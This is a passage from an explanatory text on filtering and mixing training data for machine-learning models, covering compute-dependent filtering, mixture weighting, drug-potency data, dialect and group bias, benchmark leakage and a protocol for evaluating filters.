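The same arithmetic applies to text. Nemotron-CC, a cleaned web dataset that includes some machine-written paraphrases, has 6.3 trillion tokens. The table compares a 140-billion-token experiment with a 15-trillion-token run, a typical amount of training data for a commercial model in 2025.

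| Share kept | Tokens available | Passes in a 140-billion-token run | Passes in a 15-trillion-token run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.63 trillion | 0.2 | 24 |
| 30% | 1.89 trillion | 0.07 | 8 |
| 100% | 6.3 trillion | 0.02 | 2.4 |

The small experiment never repeats any text, so it can't show the harm that strict filtering does in the large run. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeating text more than four times brought almost no gain compared with new text. To stay within four passes, the 15-trillion-token run would need at least 3.75 trillion distinct tokens, or 60% of the dataset.

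Repetition isn't the only reason to filter less as compute grows. The developers of BETR trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC without repeating any text. They measured compute in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens uses about 6 × 10²¹. With C as the number of FLOPs, the best percentage to keep was approximately:

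4 × 10⁻⁵ · C^0.25

The formula gives 4% at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 13% at 10²² and 22% at 10²³. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the largest models used to derive the formula were trained with about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The developers suggest that larger models can learn from noisier and more varied text. When they kept the model's size fixed and trained it for longer, the best percentage rose much more slowly, which fits that explanation. A second web dataset showed a similar trend, but the developers tested different percentages only with BETR's ranking, so the pattern may not hold for other filters.

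### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues tested training with no filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, filtered it in the five ways listed earlier, and trained models on each version for as many passes over the data as helped. They measured each model's average loss on three collections of cleaner text.

The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters once they had enough compute. A 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing better on unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions.

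The small sample put strict filters at a disadvantage. DCLM-Baseline kept only 2.1% of it, about 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat them roughly 700 times. The comparison with RefinedWeb is more informative because that filter kept more text and Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text beat its best result on the filtered version after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, or ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

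Mohri and colleagues extend these trends to all 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they give as the best estimate for the largest pretraining runs. With four passes over the text, that much compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The crossover estimate could be far off because it extrapolates a trend measured on up to 10 billion tokens to a dataset 24,000 times as large.

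BETR's formula would reach 100%, or no filtering, much earlier, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. But that means using all of Nemotron-CC, which its makers had already cleaned, and BETR's developers warn that the formula may not hold near 100%. Neither result supports training on raw web text at ordinary compute budgets. For 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports an average accuracy of 63.3% with all of a RefinedWeb-style dataset, 64.8% with the DCLM-Baseline filter and 66.5% with BETR.

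Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk to the training data. In one experiment, they added web documents after shuffling the words in each. This made a 15-million-parameter model worse, but a 330-million-parameter model improved if trained for long enough, even when shuffled documents outnumbered ordinary ones two to one. A shuffled document still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Even the larger model became worse at predicting the first word of a document, because there were no earlier words to indicate whether the document was shuffled.

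As with covariate shift, a large enough model can handle both kinds of text if it can distinguish them. Mohri and colleagues prove a simple version of this for linear models. If k tasks have inputs that don't overlap and each task needs one internal dimension, a model with at least k dimensions can learn them all with no error beyond the noise. A smaller model may not be able to learn them all.

Extra capacity wouldn't help if the web were full of normal-looking pages with false statements, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen". To check whether it is, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and had a language model judge them. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The search covered only a few subjects with distinctive keywords, so it provides little evidence about topics where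 false claims are common.

Their main measure, loss on clean text, also has a weakness. The classifier experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues show that a model that predicts a text collection better doesn't always score higher on benchmarks.

### Choosing mixture weights

When a developer keeps several sources, each one needs a *mixture weight*, the share of training tokens drawn from it. If source k has nₖ tokens and a weight of αₖ in a run of D tokens, the model passes over it αₖ·D/nₖ times. For example, if a 5-billion-token encyclopedia has a weight of 5% in a 1-trillion-token run, the model passes over it ten times.

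Trying many mixtures at full scale would take too much compute, so developers use small *proxy models* to choose how much weight to give each source. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie and colleagues first train a small reference model on a default mixture. They then train a second small model and keep shifting weight towards the sources where its loss exceeds the reference model's by the most. They average the source weights over that run to get the large model's mixture. Weights from a 280-million-parameter proxy raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 6.5 points compared with the Pile's default weights.

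*RegMix* (2024), by Liu and colleagues, treats choosing a data mixture as a regression problem. They trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each on different mixtures, fitted a regression that predicts loss from a mixture's proportions, and picked the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. When they compared 1-billion-parameter models trained on 64 mixtures, the model trained on the mixture they had picked did best.

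Later methods group documents by topic, format or similarity instead of by source, and some adjust the groups' weights during the main training run. All of them still treat every document in a group as equally useful. A classifier that scores each document individually avoids this.

Li and colleagues' results give some support for using small models to choose data. They compared ten ways of preparing a dataset at several model sizes. Scores from 7-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from 400-million-parameter models and 0.96 with scores from 1.4-billion-parameter models. Small models can therefore separate good datasets from bad ones, though they are less reliable when the datasets are similar in quality.

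Testing on a small proxy model can lead to too strict a filter. Of BETR's four settings, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOPs, but larger models did better with more text. A small proxy can also hide the effect of repetition. With the weights above, training a proxy on 1 billion tokens would use only 1% of the encyclopedia, while training the large model would use all of it ten times. Shrinking every source in proportion to the run, as Mohri and colleagues did with their samples, gives the proxy the same number of passes as the large model. Even then, the number of passes at which unfiltered text overtook filtered text changed with the size of the sample, so a developer should test at more than one scale.

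### Mixing sources of images and captions

*Quality Not Quantity* (2022), an early study of data mixing in image–text models, found that combining sources tended to dilute the robustness of the best one instead of adding to it. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on six sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and measured how well accuracy held up on unusual images, such as sketches. No source was best on every test.

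Goyal and colleagues view mixing more favourably because they account for repetition. In their formula, the b of a mixture of equal-sized pools is the average of the pools' values, so adding a weaker pool lowers the value of the first pass. But combining p pools also multiplies the half-life τ by p. CLIP learns by comparing each image with the captions of other images, so a larger pool provides new comparisons even for pairs the model has already seen. A mixture can therefore start out worse than its best pool but overtake it in a long training run.

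They divided a single web crawl into pools by quality score and measured accuracy rather than robustness. Their experiment shows when lower-scoring pairs become worth adding, but not whether longer training would remove the dilution that Nguyen and colleagues found when mixing sources with different collection protocols.

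## When filtering makes a model worse, and how to detect it

A filter usually discards good examples along with bad ones, so it improves a model only if removing the errors helps more than losing the good examples hurts. *Balancing Data Quantity and Quality* (Schiebroek, Landrum and Riniker, 2026) measured both effects on drug-potency data from ChEMBL. It tested a version of the metadata rule that had reduced disagreement between assays in Landrum and Riniker's earlier work.

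### Half the data for slightly cleaner labels

The team built training sets for 24 proteins, keeping IC50 and Ki values apart. They first gave all the data the same basic cleaning, which removed inexact values and likely unit errors and allowed only one assay per paper in each dataset. They then compared three ways of using what was left:

- training on every remaining assay for the protein;
- training only on assays whose recorded conditions, such as cell type and organism, matched those of the test assay;
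- multitask learning on every assay, with a separate output for each set of conditions.

Each of the 422 test sets was a single assay of 20 to 50 compounds, so differences between laboratories added no noise to the test labels. Of these assays, 325 had Ki values and 97 had IC50 values. The team removed each test assay's compounds from the training data and judged all three strategies on the same assays. They trained random forests and graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, with five random starting points for each model. They used multitask learning only with the networks.

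Matching the conditions roughly halved the training data. The table shows how much it improved agreement between assays that had measured the same compound.

| Difference between two assays | All assays | Matched assays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, in log units | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Median, in log units | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Share above 0.3 log units | 61% | 57% |
| Share above 1 log unit | 14% | 12% |

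The improvement was smaller than in the earlier study, partly because the basic cleaning had already removed some of the worst disagreements. The new matching rule was also less strict.

Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between the strategies. Random forests trained on all assays ranked compounds best, though every model ranked them poorly. Random forests trained on matched assays had the lowest median error, but it was not significantly lower than that of the all-assay forests. The neural networks did significantly worse than the all-assay forests on both measures, and no model was consistently best across the test assays.

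Multitask learning gave no advantage, although it should have combined the larger dataset with the cleaner labels. A typical network had 28 outputs, and most sets of conditions contributed only about a dozen measurements. The network could learn general chemistry from all the data, but each output still had few training examples.

As a rough calculation, suppose the disagreement is random. The error it causes in an average is then proportional to the noise variance divided by the number of examples, so a filter that keeps a fraction f of the data has to reduce the typical disagreement to √f of its old value to break even. Schiebroek and colleagues reduced the mean difference from 0.55 to 0.51 by matching, which lowers the variance by about 14%. That would offset losing about 14% of the data, but halving the data doubles the error, for a net increase of 72%. To break even, matching would have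 had to reduce the mean difference to about 0.39.

Their models didn't get nearly 72% worse, probably because noise was not the main problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity was 0.51 between compounds in the same assay and 0.20 between compounds from different assays of the same protein, which is close to that of random molecules. Adding the unmatched assays barely made the training compounds more similar to the test compounds. Neither cleaner labels nor more data of this kind would help much with unfamiliar molecules.

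The experiment didn't compare the matched assays with a random set of the same size, so it can't show whether they were better than arbitrary ones. If a random half of the assays had done equally well, the metadata would have contributed nothing. If a random half had done worse, the matched examples would have been more useful on average, but only enough to make up for the lost data.

The networks were also unstable from run to run. The median gap between the best and worst of five runs on the same test assay was 0.31 log units, compared with 0.07 for the random forests. Without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the gap was 0.41. A gap of 0.31 implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 for one run. If a developer trained one network on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, their results on a single assay would therefore typically differ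 by about 0.19 by chance alone. The gap was only 0.10 on validation compounds chosen to resemble the training data, so the instability is easy to miss when testing on such compounds.

### Why AssayMatch found a gain

Neither this study nor *AssayMatch* found that halving the data with a metadata rule beat using all of it. *AssayMatch* does report a gain, but from dropping the 10–20% of data that its learned ranking placed lowest. The simpler rule it tested, selecting assays by ontology label, also kept about half the data. That rule probably scored below the full set, since it did only as well as training on the top 30–40% of the learned ranking.

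The studies differ in several ways that could explain the remaining disagreement.

| | Schiebroek and colleagues | *AssayMatch* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Exact match on recorded conditions | Learned ranking of assay descriptions |
| Data discarded | About half | 10–20% at the best settings |
| Prediction | Potency in log units | Above or below 1 micromolar |
| Score | Calculated within each test assay | One AUROC for ten test assays together |
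| Proteins | 24 | 6 with especially large amounts of data |

The amount of data discarded is the simplest explanation, since a small improvement in the labels can outweigh a small loss of data. The learned ranking may also identify harmful assays that a metadata rule would keep, such as the unreliable carbonic anhydrase assays, whose descriptions matched. The switch from regression to classification is a less likely reason, because yes-or-no labels are less sensitive to noise and filtering should therefore help less.

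The scoring could matter more, because *AssayMatch* calculates one AUROC from the predictions for all ten test assays. Suppose most compounds in one test assay are potent and most in another are weak. If assays with similar descriptions tend to have similar shares of potent compounds, selecting by description will help each model predict the right average for its assay. This would raise the pooled AUROC without improving the ranking of compounds within either assay, much as recognising the hospital did for the X-ray models. A ranking score calculated within each assay can't rise this way.

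Choosing the best of nine smaller training sets from the test results may also have exaggerated the gain that *AssayMatch* reports.

An experiment to settle the question would run both methods on the same test assays with the same models. For each test assay, the developer would train on:

- all the data;
- the assays with matching conditions;
- the top 50% and top 85% of the learned ranking;
- random selections of whole assays, matched in size to each filtered set.

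The models would predict potency. The developer would also convert the predictions to active or inactive, and score both versions within each assay and across assays. If a model trained on the top-ranked 85% of the data beat models trained on the full set and on a random 85%, light filtering would help. If the advantage appeared only in the score across assays, it would come from better predictions of each assay's average. Comparing the top 50% with a similarly sized matched set would show whether the learned ranking is better than the metadata rule.

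### Losing variety and rare cases

A filter can improve a model's predictions for familiar cases while making them worse elsewhere. *SPARQ* (2025) filtered one pool of machine-generated reasoning problems for quality, for diversity or for both, and trained a model on each selection. On problems like those in the training data, filtering for quality worked better than filtering for diversity. On different kinds of problem, filtering for diversity alone did about as well as filtering for both. Using both gave the best results at nearly every training size. A separate experiment in the paper gave a different result for diversity on unfamiliar problems, so the benefit may depend on how the developer generates the data.

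A developer who tested only on familiar problems would have chosen the quality filter. Testing on a source that contributed no training data can reveal the drop in performance. For example, a rule that keeps only complete patient records may remove most records from small clinics. A model trained on the filtered data could then do better at the large hospitals that supplied the remaining records and worse at a clinic that supplied none.

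A filter can remove rare and difficult examples because it often can't distinguish them from errors. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) studies strong language models trained on answers from weaker ones. Filtering out uncertain answers can help, but stricter thresholds left fewer hard maths questions and removed a larger share of the questions on smaller topics. Beyond a certain threshold, the strong model's performance fell.

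To detect this, the developer can compare the share of examples the filter keeps in each topic and at each difficulty level, then have an expert check a random sample of the examples it removed. If 60 of 200 sampled examples are sound, about 30% of all removed examples are probably sound, give or take six percentage points. The developer should also score the model separately on rare cases.

### Losing dialects and social groups

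Filters can also remove some people's writing more often than others'. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI used to choose training data for GPT-3, an early large language model. The classifier's reference set was books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. They applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools.

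Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas received higher scores. With other factors held constant, a newspaper from a school in an entirely rural county scored 6.9 percentage points lower than one from an entirely urban county. A doubling of local home values was associated with a score one point higher. These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

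The subject had a larger effect. Opinion articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets had similar scores, so the scores didn't indicate accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues examined what the classifier would remove, but they didn't train language models on the filtered text, so their study doesn't show how the filtering would affect a model. They cite a 2021 study by Leo Gao, which found that filtering aggressively with this kind of classifier lowered performance on later tasks.

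*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined a filter that keeps the 30% of image–caption pairs whose captions best match their images. The filter kept 48% of pairs with English captions, the highest share for any common language. It kept a smaller share of pairs whose captions mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people than of pairs whose captions mentioned other identities.

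The filter also widened an existing imbalance between men and women. In about 11,000 images with a single face, software classified 42.1% more faces as male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points, at roughly 29% for male faces and 25% for female faces. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification". A second method of classifying the images also showed the gender gap widening, from 26% to 39%. The pattern didn't hold for every group. Images that the second method classified as showing white people were the most common, but they passed less often than those it classified as showing Black or Latino people.

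Later work on dialect found larger differences. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 collections of training text for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Its detector assigned 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb, a cleaned web collection, to this dialect, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, a version restricted to text that a classifier rated as educational. The study also tested 16 filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove documents the detector assigned to African American Language than those it assigned to mainstream white English.

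The detector was unreliable, though. When native speakers checked samples from another collection, they found features of the dialect in 45% of texts with detector scores between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those scoring above 0.9. Many of the other high-scoring texts were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a filter should remove. The test of 16 filters used documents with scores of at least 0.8, so some of the difference may come from junk text. A developer would need a sample that speakers had checked to measure the effect on people who speak the dialect.

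Rewriting a document while keeping its content can show whether a filter responds to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia. Three classifiers that rate educational value rejected the original but accepted the rewrite for about 5–7% of the documents. For the one classifier they tested by subject, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The language model may have changed some of the content too, so these percentages only approximate the effect of style.

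If few of a group's examples pass the filter, the developer should compare the model's test scores for that group with and without the filter. A low pass rate alone doesn't prove that the model will serve the group badly, because the discarded examples may be useless or the remaining ones may be enough.

### Fitting the filter to the test

Choosing a filter by its score on one benchmark can make the model worse at other tasks. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) compares image–caption models trained on the top 10% and top 20% of pairs. Training on the top 10% gave higher accuracy on ImageNet but lower average accuracy across tasks. A developer who checked only ImageNet would therefore discard too much data for general use.

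A filter can also raise a benchmark score by concentrating leaked test questions, since many public exam questions appear on the web. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a set of French and English language models, describes an experiment that mixed 35 benchmark questions and their answers with 99,965 web documents and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. The classifier that Li and colleagues used for DCLM-Baseline placed all 25 questions from two of the three benchmarks in its top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make such questions' share of the training text about 20 times as large. A classifier trained on general ratings of writing quality did not have this effect.

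It is less clear how much this leakage inflates scores. *Gaperon* reports that 24% of MMLU's exam questions appear word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers used the DCLM classifier. The figure for its predecessor was 1%. One version of OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the questions found in its training data than on the rest. But EuroLLM, another team's model, had a similar gap of 6.4 points between the same two groups of questions, so the leaked questions may be easier or more common on the web.

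An 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model deliberately trained on test questions scored 64.9% on MMLU, compared with 52.0% for a version that wasn't. The developers consider such heavy leakage of test questions unlikely in ordinary training data. To check whether leakage explains a filter's advantage, a developer can search for test questions in the text before and after filtering, then see whether the advantage remains on questions that appear in neither the filtered nor the unfiltered text.

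### Cleaning the test set with the same rule

If a developer applies the same filter to the training and test data, it removes the test cases that could show the filter made the model worse. Suppose a filter removes patients with unusual readings. The invented counts below compare models trained with and without those patients.

| Test patients | Number | Correct, full training set | Correct, filtered training set |
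| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical readings | 900 | 810 (90%) | 828 (92%) |
| Unusual readings | 100 | 70 (70%) | 40 (40%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 868 (86.8%) |

Accuracy appears to rise from 90% to 92% on a filtered test set, but it falls from 88% to 86.8% on all the patients the hospital will treat.

Nait Saada and colleagues found a similar split in language models. They divided a reference collection of documents into tenths by quality score, then tested models trained with increasingly strict filters. Stricter filtering made the models steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring tenth. A test set filtered by the same classifier would have shown only the improvement. Whether the loss matters depends on the target, because the highest-scoring documents were the most similar to the science questions the team used to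 judge the models.

They also propose a strict test of whether a filter selects better data in general: a model trained on the filtered data should do at least as well on unfiltered data as a model trained on unfiltered data. When they made text worse by shuffling the words in some documents, models trained on cleaner text usually passed this test. Text selected by the quality classifier showed no such pattern, although it improved scores on science questions. A filter can therefore help with a particular task without making the data better for every purpose.

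Wrong test labels still need correcting. An expert can check the labels, or a laboratory can repeat the measurements, without removing the difficult cases. The people doing this should not know which model got each case right.

### A protocol for judging a filter

1. Set aside an untouched test set from the target before building the filter. Use a separate validation set, also from the target and unfiltered, to choose the filter's settings.
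2. Try a range of thresholds, such as removing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data. For each one, train a size-matched control on a random selection. If the filter removes whole assays or hospitals, the control should too.
3. Train every model with several random seeds, which set its starting point, and use the same seeds and data splits throughout. With four thresholds, their four controls and the full dataset, five seeds require 45 models. If the filtered data beats the random selection but not the full dataset, the filter finds better examples but removes too many. The developer could then give the suspect examples less weight instead.
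4. Choose the threshold on the validation set, then compare the chosen filter with the full dataset and the control on the test set. Report results for each important group and for rare cases, along with the number of test cases in each.
5. Repeat the comparison on a source that contributed no data to either the model or the filter. This matters most when people will use the model at new sites.
6. Keep a record of what each rule removed, by source, group and label, and save the removed examples so that it is possible to restore them. *CuraWeb* (2026) gives a breakdown of this kind for web text. One stage of its filtering removed 24.8% of the documents, with especially high losses among adult content, online communities, games and reference pages. A developer might want to lose the adult content but should check a sample of the reference pages before training.
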